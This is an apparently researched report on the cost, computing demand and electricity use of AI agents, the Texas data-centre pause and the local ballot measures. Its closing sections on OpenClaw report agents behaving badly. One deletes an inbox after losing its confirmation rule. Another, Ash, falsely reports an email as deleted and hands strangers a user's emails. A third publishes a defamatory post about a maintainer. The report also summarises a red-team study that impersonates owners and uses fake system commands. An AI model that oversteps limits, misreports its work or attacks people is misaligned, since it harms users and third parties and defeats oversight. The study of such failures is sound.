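Even a paid service can struggle with costs. Grok Bot, released in August, had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Subscribers then began to run out of their weekly allowance days early. When one of them asked for a reset, Elon Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", but he gave no figures for either. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High* adds that Grok's official account confirmed it had adjusted allowances because of these costs. A fault in the usage display had also overstated many users' usage.

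Until December, Dots were available only on ChatGPT plans starting at $100 a month for individuals. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan and to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. The company now has more than 100 million paying subscribers, counting business plans, and 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat. OpenAI has not said whether people without a subscription will get a Dot.

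OpenAI credits the lower price to more efficient models. At first every Dot used GPT-6 Astra, the company's largest model. In November, OpenAI began sending some tasks to a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and later that month it released GPT-6.2 Sol. By OpenAI's own LifeVal measurements, Sol costs about one seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

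How much this saves depends on how much of the work the cheaper model can do. If tasks that account for a share s of the original cost move to a model that costs one seventh as much, the new cost is

(1 − s) + s/7

of the old one. With s at 80 percent, the total falls to 31 percent, a saving of about a factor of three. Even if every task moved to the cheaper model, the factor would only be seven. To save more, OpenAI would have to reduce the number of steps, shorten what the model reads at each step, or make the cheap model cheaper still.

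The price has fallen from $100 to $20, but costs may not have fallen by the same factor. OpenAI limits daily use and, as Bonifacic notes, doesn't disclose the limits. It has raised them temporarily for the wider launch, and lets Enterprise customers use Dots at no extra charge until 13 January 2027. Many subscribers may rarely or never use a Dot. If so, their fees help pay for the others.

### What one agent costs

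Analysts at Deutsche Bank estimate the capital cost of Muse at $25 to $50 for each user's agent, because each runs on its own virtual machine. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, estimates that someone who uses the free version heavily and regularly could cost Meta more than $50 a month.

The two figures can't simply be added together, because capital cost is spending on equipment that lasts for years, and Hindustan Times does not say what period the Deutsche Bank estimate covers. If it is a one-time expense, equipment would cost $250 million to $500 million for 10 million agents and $25 billion to $50 billion for a billion agents. The real amount could be lower, because always-on agents are idle most of the time and many can share the same hardware.

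SiliconANGLE reports that Muse's free allowance goes up to 100 million tokens a week. If a short chat exchange takes 1,000 tokens, someone who sends a chatbot 50 messages a day uses about 350,000 tokens a week. A Muse user who reached the weekly limit would use nearly 300 times as many tokens.

Much of that total would be text the model has already read. If cached reads made up 92 percent of the tokens, as in the Bun rewrite, about 8 million a week would need full computation, or 23 times the chatbot user's count. An agent can use one or two orders of magnitude more computation than a busy chat user, depending on how cached text is counted. But this compares the most that a free Muse account allows with the usage of a keen but ordinary chat user, and few people are likely to reach the limit every week.

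A user who did reach the full allowance, about 433 million tokens a month, would probably cost Meta well over $50. Reading alone would cost $433 at $1 per million tokens, the price for cached reads that fits the Bun bill. Meta's actual cost may be lower, because Muse uses the company's own model, Muse Spark, which may be much cheaper to run, and a company's costs are usually lower than the prices it charges customers.

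### From millions of users to hundreds of millions

As an average for all users, on the other hand, $50 a month is almost certainly too high. It is still useful for an upper-end calculation. With N daily users who each cost c dollars a month, and a gain in efficiency by a factor of e, the yearly cost is

12 × N × c / e

Meta's figure of 10 million is the number of people who have set up accounts, and many of them may have tried the agent once and left. If a quarter of them, or 2.5 million people, use it every day and each costs Meta $50 a month, the total would be $1.5 billion a year. That is a large sum for a new product, but Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter alone.

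Zuckerberg expects Muse to serve "billions of people". At the same cost per user, 250 million daily users would cost $150 billion a year, more than the $135 billion to $145 billion that Meta expects to invest in equipment and buildings in 2026. He also expects to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year, and a tenfold gain would reduce the $150 billion to $15 billion.

The Vals estimate is for heavy, regular use, and most people probably need far less. An agent that sorts ten emails and sends one reminder takes a few short runs a day, while one that compares hundreds of apartments may take thousands of steps. If one daily user in ten costs $50 a month and the other nine cost $5 each, the average is $9.50, about a fifth of the upper-end figure. The $5 is an assumption, since Meta has not published its costs.

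| Daily users | Yearly cost at $50 a month each | Yearly cost at $9.50 a month each | At $9.50, after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $1.5 billion | $285 million | $28.5 million |
| 250 million | $150 billion | $28.5 billion | $2.85 billion |

Under these assumptions, heavy users are one in ten but account for more than half of the cost. That explains why companies limit usage and sell larger allowances separately. A weekly cap affects few people but removes the most expensive work.

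The same upper-end assumption gives a similar result for OpenAI. If each of its 100 million paying subscribers had a Dot that cost the company $50 a month, the bill would be $60 billion a year, about 1.5 times OpenAI's revenue at the current rate of about $10 billion a quarter. At an average of $9.50 a month, the bill would be $11.4 billion a year, which OpenAI could more easily cover, although it also has to pay for everything else in ChatGPT.

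Meta hopes that shopping will pay for Muse. Zuckerberg said on the October call, covered in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, that shopping is already the most common use, with an average purchase of $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee for sales the agent brings them. A fee of 2 percent, chosen here for illustration, would earn Meta $4 on an average purchase. A user who costs $50 a month would have to make 12 or 13 such purchases a month to cover that, but only one or two after a tenfold gain in efficiency. At the assumed average cost of $9.50, two or three would be enough today.

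Such fees would also give Meta a reason to prefer an agent that encourages its user to buy things. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) says that Muse's unprompted suggestions have to meet a high standard and that people can turn them off. But a suggestion needs no approval, and a permission check won't reveal whether the agent recommended a product because it suits the user or because the seller pays.

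Meta's advertising business covers the cost for now. Zuckerberg said the company isn't charging everyone from the start because Muse will become more valuable as more people and businesses join, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). He also said Meta would start earning money from Muse sooner than it usually does from new products.

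Cutting the cost per user tenfold would not necessarily reduce the total. In the upper-end example, the number of users grows a hundredfold, so the yearly bill still rises from $1.5 billion to $15 billion. It would rise further if cheaper agents encouraged people to assign them more work. If part of the saving came from cheaper chips, computation per user would fall by less than cost per user. Asher Spector, who co-founded a startup that works on more efficient AI, told the Wall Street Journal that a hundredfold increase in demand for agents cannot be met with a hundredfold increase in computing capacity.

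## Whether chips and electricity can meet the demand

Spector's hundredfold increase in demand is hypothetical. Whether agents will cause anything like it depends on how many people use them and how much computation each user needs. Some of the largest estimates come from chip-makers, who sell more chips if customers believe those estimates.

### What the chip-makers claim

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and ran it until November 2026. In March he told the company's annual conference that "computing demand has increased by 1 million times in the last two years", according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). He got this figure by multiplying two rough estimates. He estimated that each piece of work took about 10,000 times as much computation as before, because models now reason at length and act as agents, and that people used them about 100 times as much. He called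 the result a feeling that everyone in the industry shared.

Huang's later figures were much lower. In May he told CNBC that the computation needed for agents had grown 1,000 percent (11-fold) compared with generative AI, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Nvidia CEO Huang sends blunt new message on AI compute boom* (2026). In August he said an agent needs "15x to 100x" as much computation as a person using the model, NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings* reports. He added that Nvidia, which has about 40,000 employees, would one day have 400,000 or even 4 million agents "running continuously".

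Nvidia's sales make it hard to believe that demand for inference grew a millionfold in two years. The company's data-centre revenue rose 110 percent in the year to October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Two years at that pace would make sales 4.4 times as large. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, accepts an outside estimate that one new generation of chips did 50 times as much inference per watt as the last. Together, the two increases would allow about 220 times as much inference, so demand that had grown a millionfold would be more than 4,000 times what the chips could serve. Chips were scarce, but customers who renewed rentals of older ones paid at most twice the original rate.

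The August range of 15 to 100 is more plausible. It is consistent with usage, since the average Codex user's agents wrote at least 20 times as much text as ChatGPT wrote for its average user.

### When the total rises tenfold

Total computation is the product of four numbers:

users × runs per user × tokens per run × operations per token

A chat exchange counts here as a very short run. Huang's factor of 100 belongs to the first two numbers and his factor of 10,000 to the last two. To multiply them, he has to assume that the extra work applies to all the extra use. If only a share p of users have agents, and each of these needs k times the computation of a chat user, the total is

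(1 − p) + pk

times what it would be if everyone only chatted. If 1 percent of users need 1,000 times as much, this gives 0.99 + 10, and the total rises about 11-fold although 99 percent of people have changed nothing.

| Share of users with agents | Each needs 20 times as much | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 10.9 | 101 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 50.5 | 501 |

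ChatGPT's personal accounts were near the top left of this table in June, when Codex added at most a fifth to the text the models wrote.

A 1,000-fold increase is high for one person's total daily computation, even if a single agent task can take 1,000 times as much as a short chat answer. Someone who delegates five tasks a day, each equal to 500 chat answers, uses 50 times as much computation as someone who sends 50 chat messages a day. An engineer with several agents running all day could use 1,000 times as much.

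Greater efficiency can offset much of the growth. If all AI work needed a tenth of the computation, the 11-fold rise would shrink to 1.1-fold. Zuckerberg expects a tenfold gain within a year, but only for Muse, and in cost rather than computation. If agents needed a tenth of the computation and chat stayed the same, the total would still roughly double (0.99 for agents plus 1 for chat).

### Idle agents and better models

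Most always-on agents are idle for most of the day, unlike Huang's, which run continuously. If Nvidia's 4 million agents were active 1 percent of the time, as in Cloudflare's illustration, about 40,000 would be working at any moment, or one per employee. Coding and research agents are active for much more of the day, so the average share of time that agents are active depends on what people use them for.

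Models also need less computation each year for the same work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between companies explain part of the fall. To exclude these effects, the paper looked only at open models, which any company can offer, and divided out the decline in hardware prices. That left a factor of about 3 a year from better algorithms, which is the closest of these figures to the saving in computation.

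The estimate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which draws on work by the same group, gives a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. A tenfold gain would take about two years at the central value, more than five at the lower end and a little over one at the upper end. Meta would therefore probably also need cheaper chips, or smaller models for the easy steps, to reach its target in a year.

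Some of the savings shift computation from inference to training. A company can train a small model for longer, or on the output of a large one, so that it takes less computation to use. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training computation reduces inference computation about tenfold. This is worthwhile for a model that runs billions of times, but it adds to the work of the chips used in training.

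According to Anthropic's guide to always-on agents, its model Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78 percent less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long programming jobs, compared with 40 percent less on typical workloads. These are the company's own figures, and cost per solved task can fall faster than computation if the new model also succeeds more often. For example, if the old model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each solved task costs $20. If the new one costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 91 percent of the time, each solved task costs $4.40, which is 78 percent less. But each attempt costs only 60 percent less, so a user who gives the agent each job once saves no more than that.

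### Cheaper tokens, more expensive tasks

The price of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the task uses. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May. A task that uses 2.5 times as many tokens as it did in May therefore costs about the same.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell, while the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. Sorting the same ten emails therefore costs less every year, but someone who always gives the newest model the hardest job it can manage, as heavy users of background agents often do, may pay more.

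It is unclear which trend is stronger for completed tasks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) constructs a price index for AI services and tries to extend it to the price per task by multiplying each model's list price by the number of tokens it writes on a fixed set of tests. The result is too uncertain to show whether the price per task rose or fell. The index applies token counts from July or August 2026 to every earlier month, so it can't detect changes in a model's token use. The method also counts only output tokens, although agents read more tokens than they write.

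Even if tasks do become cheaper, total computation can rise because people order more of them. Suppose an efficiency gain by a factor of e lowers the price of a task by the same factor, and use rises by e^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Total computation then changes by a factor of

e^(ε − 1)

With a tenfold gain, the total falls to about a third if the elasticity is 0.5 and roughly triples if it is 1.5. Economists call the increase the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

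Recent prices look more like the second outcome. Kress said that rental rates for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips had risen more than 60 percent since their introduction, while tokens became cheaper. Rents would be unlikely to rise that much if efficiency were leaving chips idle. But new users, new products and larger models were also adding to demand in the same months, so it is unclear from the rents how much of the growth in demand came from cheaper tokens. The rental figure also comes from Nvidia, which benefits when investors expect chips to stay scarce.

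### Chips, memory and ordinary processors

In March, Huang expected at least $1 trillion of demand for two generations of Nvidia's chips through 2027. Technology companies were investing about $700 billion in infrastructure at the time, according to Fortune (2026). By November, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

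Nvidia says the latest increase was mainly for memory. Long agent runs use a lot of it because the cache covers every token in the context. For each token, a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer needs about 0.33 megabytes. A chat of 1,000 tokens therefore takes up about a third of a gigabyte, and a 200-step run that ends with 408,000 tokens in its context takes up about 134 gigabytes. While the agent waits for a test to finish, the operator must either keep all of that in memory or compute it again later.

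Agents also increase the need for ordinary processors, or CPUs. The model runs on specialized chips, but CPUs open web pages, read files and run programs, according to an Amazon article promoting its Graviton processors. Meta is using tens of millions of Graviton cores for its agents. Kress said agents had pushed demand for CPUs far above supply, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*, and Nvidia expects its CPU revenue to more than double in its next financial year.

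If the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year, roughly as Nvidia's sales have, and better algorithms each year triple how much of the same work a chip can do, capacity grows sixfold a year. It would then take about 16 months to meet an 11-fold rise in demand and about two and a half years to meet a hundredfold rise. Spector is right about the chips alone, since a hundredfold increase takes nearly seven years at one doubling a year.

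This calculation is optimistic. It assumes that agents get a constant share of the chips, although companies also want chips for training, and that people remain content with the same quality of work. It also assumes that someone can pay for the chips and find a building with enough electricity to run them. Kress said that many AI laboratories and specialized cloud companies are growing faster than their finances can support, and called land, power and buildings critical.

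### How much electricity agents use

A data centre can't draw more power than its connection allows, however many chips its owner buys. Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $40 billion before any computers are installed. Owners therefore want as many tokens as possible from each watt, and more efficient chips let an existing site produce more.

If a coding task uses 150 watt-hours, Bahi's rough estimate, a billion such tasks a day would use 150 gigawatt-hours, an average of 6.25 gigawatts. That is about 7 percent of the Texas grid's record demand of a little over 90 gigawatts. If a billion people each delegated ten such tasks a day, the average would be 62.5 gigawatts. Sorting email takes far less energy than a coding task.

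Published estimates of how AI's electricity use divides between training and inference (running trained models) are weak. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites figures that put inference at about a third in 2023, 60 to 70 percent in 2024 and a projected two thirds in 2026. The share roughly doubles in a year and then stops growing, which suggests that the figures come from different methods. They also don't separate agents from chat. If inference takes two thirds of the electricity, an 11-fold rise in inference with no change in training would raise AI's total electricity use about 7.7-fold, assuming no gain in efficiency.

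### The pause in Texas

Requests for power are a poor guide to what data centres will use. By August, developers had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, to connect more than 1,800 projects. About 90 percent were data centres, and together the projects would need more than 474 gigawatts, five times the grid's record demand. In September ERCOT provisionally placed 204 projects requesting 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects requesting 302.2 gigawatts from its first group study, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the demand "will not actually come here".

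In 2015 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed a law that exempts large data centres from sales tax for 20 years, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development". Rural communities then objected to the strain on the grid and on local water supplies. Mesa (2026) recounts in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that by June 2026 Abbott, who was running for re-election, wanted to end the tax break and keep data centres out of rural neighbourhoods.

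On 3 August Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection. The same day ERCOT paused its group study and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that industry leaders praised the audit, while policy experts doubted that it would do much to slow construction. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT finished its review.

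Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called a temporary pause "a scam" and predicted that he would lift it right after the election. She defeated him on 3 November. On 13 November Abbott's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on the effects on communities, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. The campaign group Public Citizen objected that ERCOT had not shown those communities its results, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

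Texas has ended only its permit pause, despite several headlines that it had lifted its freeze. As of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed its approvals, and a data centre with a building permit still needs electricity. ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December, and the utility commission is to discuss them a week later. Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules.

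The commission's staff have also proposed a standard contract under which a data centre would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects it to the grid. This answers the objection that other customers pay for lines built to serve data centres, but it doesn't settle who pays if new data centres drive up the price of electricity itself.

### The November votes

On the day Abbott lost, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers counted up to 47 measures, with almost the same result. Many of the measures are narrower than a ban. Those in the Midwest usually capped electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Some measures last only for a set period, such as 180 days.

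At 150 watt-hours per coding task, a 25-megawatt data centre running at full power could handle about 4 million tasks a day. A 25-megawatt cap therefore still allows a substantial data centre, but it excludes the sites of several hundred megawatts that AI companies prefer.

Ohio had about half of the ballot measures on data centres. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that voters in Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76 and 77 percent in favour. In Sunbury, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, more than 78 percent backed a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, which blocks a $2 billion site Amazon had planned. One measure in Kansas bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers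 on the Ballot* (2026).

Opponents say that data centres raise electricity bills, use scarce water, pollute the air and make noise, often while receiving tax breaks. Organizers in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) also say that companies tend to choose Black and low-income communities. They trace the current resistance to Memphis, where residents fought pollution from a site owned by Musk's xAI. Many people mainly want a say in what happens in their community, and an organizer in Sunbury told a local broadcaster that the ban gives residents more of one, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

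Supporters of data centres point to investment, jobs and tax revenue. The only vote they won was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people where a company is already building a 280-megawatt site. About three quarters of the 430 voters there rejected a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026) reports that the mayor had said the site would bring in $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, about $1,750 per resident, and that the regional chamber of commerce warned that the measure would drive projects away. The measure's organizer said he was concerned about the process and wasn't trying to stop the data centre.

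Across all the local votes, 77 percent of about 266,000 voters supported limits, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues from an outlet that campaigns against data centres. Places that hold such a vote usually have a dispute already, so the figure can't represent the whole country. National polls show similar opposition, however. In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75 percent of respondents opposed data centres in their own communities.

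There is little sign that agents caused the opposition. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reported that towns or counties in at least 14 states had already paused construction by December 2025, well before Muse or Dots existed. But agents are among the products that will have fewer new sites to run on.

### What the companies are doing

After the election, executives at Meta and OpenAI said they expected data centres to become harder to build, and Hindustan Times reports that efficiency became more important to companies that offer agents. In Texas, developers rushed to get permits before Hinojosa takes office, and some plan to generate their own electricity from gas to depend less on the grid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. SpaceX has already received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data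 centre at its Texas base, FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports. Gas turbines avoid the wait for a grid connection but add to the pollution that residents complain about.

Companies have also tried persuasion. Meta ran advertisements that presented its data centres as good for rural towns, and Musk spent $474 million supporting Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates in the midterms. But Amazon dropped plans for four data centres in Northern Virginia after a public outcry, and the land will be used for housing.

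The local votes will have little effect on how much computation agents can use next year. Amazon had not planned to start building in Sunbury until 2028, state laws often protect projects that already have approval, and a company rejected by one town can look for another. A statewide moratorium would be harder to avoid. Hinojosa has promised one in Texas, and Amy Acton, the new governor-elect of Ohio, supported one in her campaign. The National Law Review expects owners of sites that already have power and permits to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents. If rents rise, companies that run agents in rented data centres would pay more for the same computation.

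## Agents people run themselves: OpenClaw and the Agents of Chaos experiment

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that spread in early 2026. It runs on a computer that the user provides, unlike Muse and Dots, which run in data centres their makers control. No company operates OpenClaw. The user chooses the model, decides which accounts the agent can reach, and is often the only person supervising it.

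### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is a harness that connects a language model to chat apps, tools and timers. When run on a personal computer, it can access all the files, passwords and services there by default, so it can act through its user's accounts, for example by sending email from the user's address.

The agent keeps its memory in ordinary text files. One describes its personality, and others contain its instructions, facts about the user, long-term notes and a log for each day. The harness puts the main files into the model's context at every turn. The agent can edit all of them, including its instructions, so what it writes one day may change how it acts days later.

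By default, a timer in OpenClaw starts a run called a heartbeat every 30 minutes. The model works through a checklist and, if nothing needs attention, returns a fixed code. The harness discards that reply, so the user sees nothing, but the run still takes computation. OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat* puts a run with the full conversation history at about 100,000 tokens. At 48 runs a day, that is 4.8 million tokens, nearly 100 times what a person uses by exchanging 50 short messages a day with a chatbot. A five-minute cache would expire between runs, so at $10 per million tokens, the input price that fits the Bun bill, an agent with a long history and nothing to do would cost $48 a day.

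Users can avoid most of this token use by starting each heartbeat without the conversation history, though this setting is off by default. Each heartbeat then needs only 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, or at most 240,000 a day. Users can also choose a cheaper model for heartbeats or restrict them to certain hours. If they give each checklist item its own interval, the harness doesn't call the model when nothing is due.

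It is hard to tell how many people run such agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that grew up around OpenClaw, had more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. But 404 Media says in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that a huge amount of the activity there clearly came from people pretending to be agents.

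### What early users gained, and how much they had to watch

Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, asked an agent to have his clothes picked up for dry cleaning. It emailed the cleaner, agreed on a time, checked his doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and told him when the job was done. Goldman (2026) reported this and other experiences for Fortune in February, in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. In a post celebrating such agents, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that his agent did eight hours of work while he slept, organizing his files, drafting three project plans and booking his travel.

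Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting. This worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Her instruction was only text in the model's context, and harnesses often shorten the context during long tasks. An approval rule in the harness would have stopped the deletion even if the model no longer had the instruction.

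Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that an agent that gets 95 percent of steps right becomes "chaotic" over 20 steps. If errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, its chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To finish nine such tasks out of ten, it would have to get about 99.5 percent of steps right. Agents that test their own work can do better because they can repair some mistakes, but they may be unable to undo others, such as deleting an inbox.

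The people Goldman interviewed therefore mostly gave agents work where mistakes would do little harm. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the company AI21 Labs, suggested having an agent read 10,000 websites overnight and pick out interesting items. Greenstein would let an agent scan his LinkedIn messages while he slept, but not answer customers, and compared it to "a toddler that needs to be overseen." Users reported checking logs, reviewing results and stepping in before things went wrong. Goldman gives no figures for how long this took, so it is unclear how much time the agents saved overall.

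### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), also published in February, describes an experiment in which people set out to make OpenClaw agents fail. A team led from Northeastern University set up six agents. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers wrote to the agents by email and on the chat service Discord. Some made ordinary requests, while others tried to trick the agents or wear them down.

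Each agent had an email account and its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. It could run any command on that machine, install programs and rewrite its own instructions. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' personal computers. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings, but other people could send it messages too.

"Agents of Chaos" describes 11 cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents withstood an attack. These are case studies and can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures are possible, which takes only one example, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. For instance, several researchers failed to pass themselves off as an agent's owner before one succeeded.

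The agents were also less independent than the term "autonomous agent" suggests, and people started most of the actions in the study. An agent could have written itself a list of tasks and worked through it at each heartbeat, but the agents hardly ever did this, even when told to act on their own. They asked their owners for detailed instructions instead. Their timers often failed to start, which may have contributed, but the agents did not become more independent after a software update in the second week fixed part of the problem.

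### Conversations and programs that did not stop

The case most relevant to unattended work began when two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be replying to each other endlessly. Their owner panicked and shut Flux down, but a person had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages. The team then tried four ways of producing a real loop.

First, a researcher asked Ash to check its files for recent changes until there were none. Ash found one changed file, kept checking at increasing intervals for about three minutes, and then stopped. The request had a clear end condition, and Ash applied it sensibly.

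Next, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two small programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. Neither program had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly warned of wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

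In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux received its own messages back, marked with its user name, and treated them as messages from a second copy of itself. It posted its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

The longest loop began when the researcher told both agents to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. It lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents moved on from the opening question to designing a protocol for working together, and Flux set a timer to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

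A researcher had started this conversation by giving the agents an instruction with no end point, and nothing in the harness limited how long they could follow it. The researcher was not the agents' owner, so a stranger could use the same kind of request to run up someone else's bill.

However, the conversation took little computation. It used 60,000 tokens over nine days, or under 7,000 a day. A single heartbeat with a full history can take more than 60,000, and nine days of such heartbeats would take about 43 million. If the conversation's total counts only the messages themselves, the true figure was higher, because the agents also reread earlier text. Even so, a daily spending limit might not have caught the conversation, while a limit on the number of replies or an expiry date would have.

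Ash's two background programs used processor time and cluttered the owner's machine, but they needed no inference, because ordinary software can monitor a file without calling a model. A timer that calls the model uses more computation in the long run. An agent that checks for messages every half hour, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per check, would use 35 million to 88 million tokens a year even if no message ever arrived. The owner may not know the timer exists, because the agent created it during another task and reported success.

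Storage can fill up in the same way. A researcher asked two other agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. When she also sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each, the email server stopped working, and the agents had not warned their owner.

### A false report and a stranger's orders

Natalie Shapira, who did not own Ash, emailed the agent a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret and then to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email and eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, which Shapira approved twice. Ash then reset the email program on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The reset had only removed Ash's access to email, which the owner had to set up again by hand.

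A program that searched the mailbox for the message after the reset would have shown in a second that the report was false. Shapira and colleagues later describe the incident as the deletion of the owner's "entire mail server", but the messages on the provider's server survived.

Ash also took orders from people who had no authority over it. Another researcher claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine unrelated ones. Doug and Mira, two agents running Claude Opus 4.6, carried out most of the commands non-owners sent them, such as listing and transferring files, as long as the requests did not look harmful.

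But the agents also refused many requests. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even though the researcher insisted it was a harmless exercise. Another rejected more than 14 variations of a trick that used fake system commands. Mira moved a file for a researcher, but Doug refused the same request and warned Mira that the researcher was probing them both. The two agreed to be more careful. These refusals are encouraging, but an owner who saw them could not have predicted that Ash would hand over the emails.

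Stored memory can also be corrupted, and an agent that relies on it will then carry the error into later runs.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Unlike Shapira and colleagues, Scott Shambaugh had not agreed to take part in an experiment. He is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, software for drawing charts in the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Because the project received so much poor AI-written code, it requires a person who understands each contribution to be involved in submitting it.

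In February an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement for a task that the project had labelled as suitable for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh saw that an AI agent had sent it and closed the request. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that named him, accused him of prejudice and claimed that he felt threatened by AI. According to Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as facts.

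The agent later apologized and kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh later wrote that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. He had recognized at once that an AI agent wrote the blog post, and he published his own account. Someone who knew less about such agents might have thought the agent's post came from an obsessive stranger.

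The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the project as a social experiment in which an OpenClaw agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to set timers for almost everything and to blog frequently about its work.

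The operator says they supervised the agent only through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me", which in effect gave it standing permission to reply to anyone in public. The operator denies having ordered the attack or read the post before it went online. One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", which contradicts the rest and is probably missing a "not".

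The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to hold strong opinions and not back down. The operator does not know when some of these lines appeared, and the agent could edit the file. Another instruction in the file, "Don't be an asshole", did not prevent the attack.

Shambaugh considered three explanations and put a probability on each.

| Explanation | Probability | Main evidence for it |
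|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without being told to | 75% | The long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them; the operator's own writing is quite different; the agent apologized and attacked nobody else |
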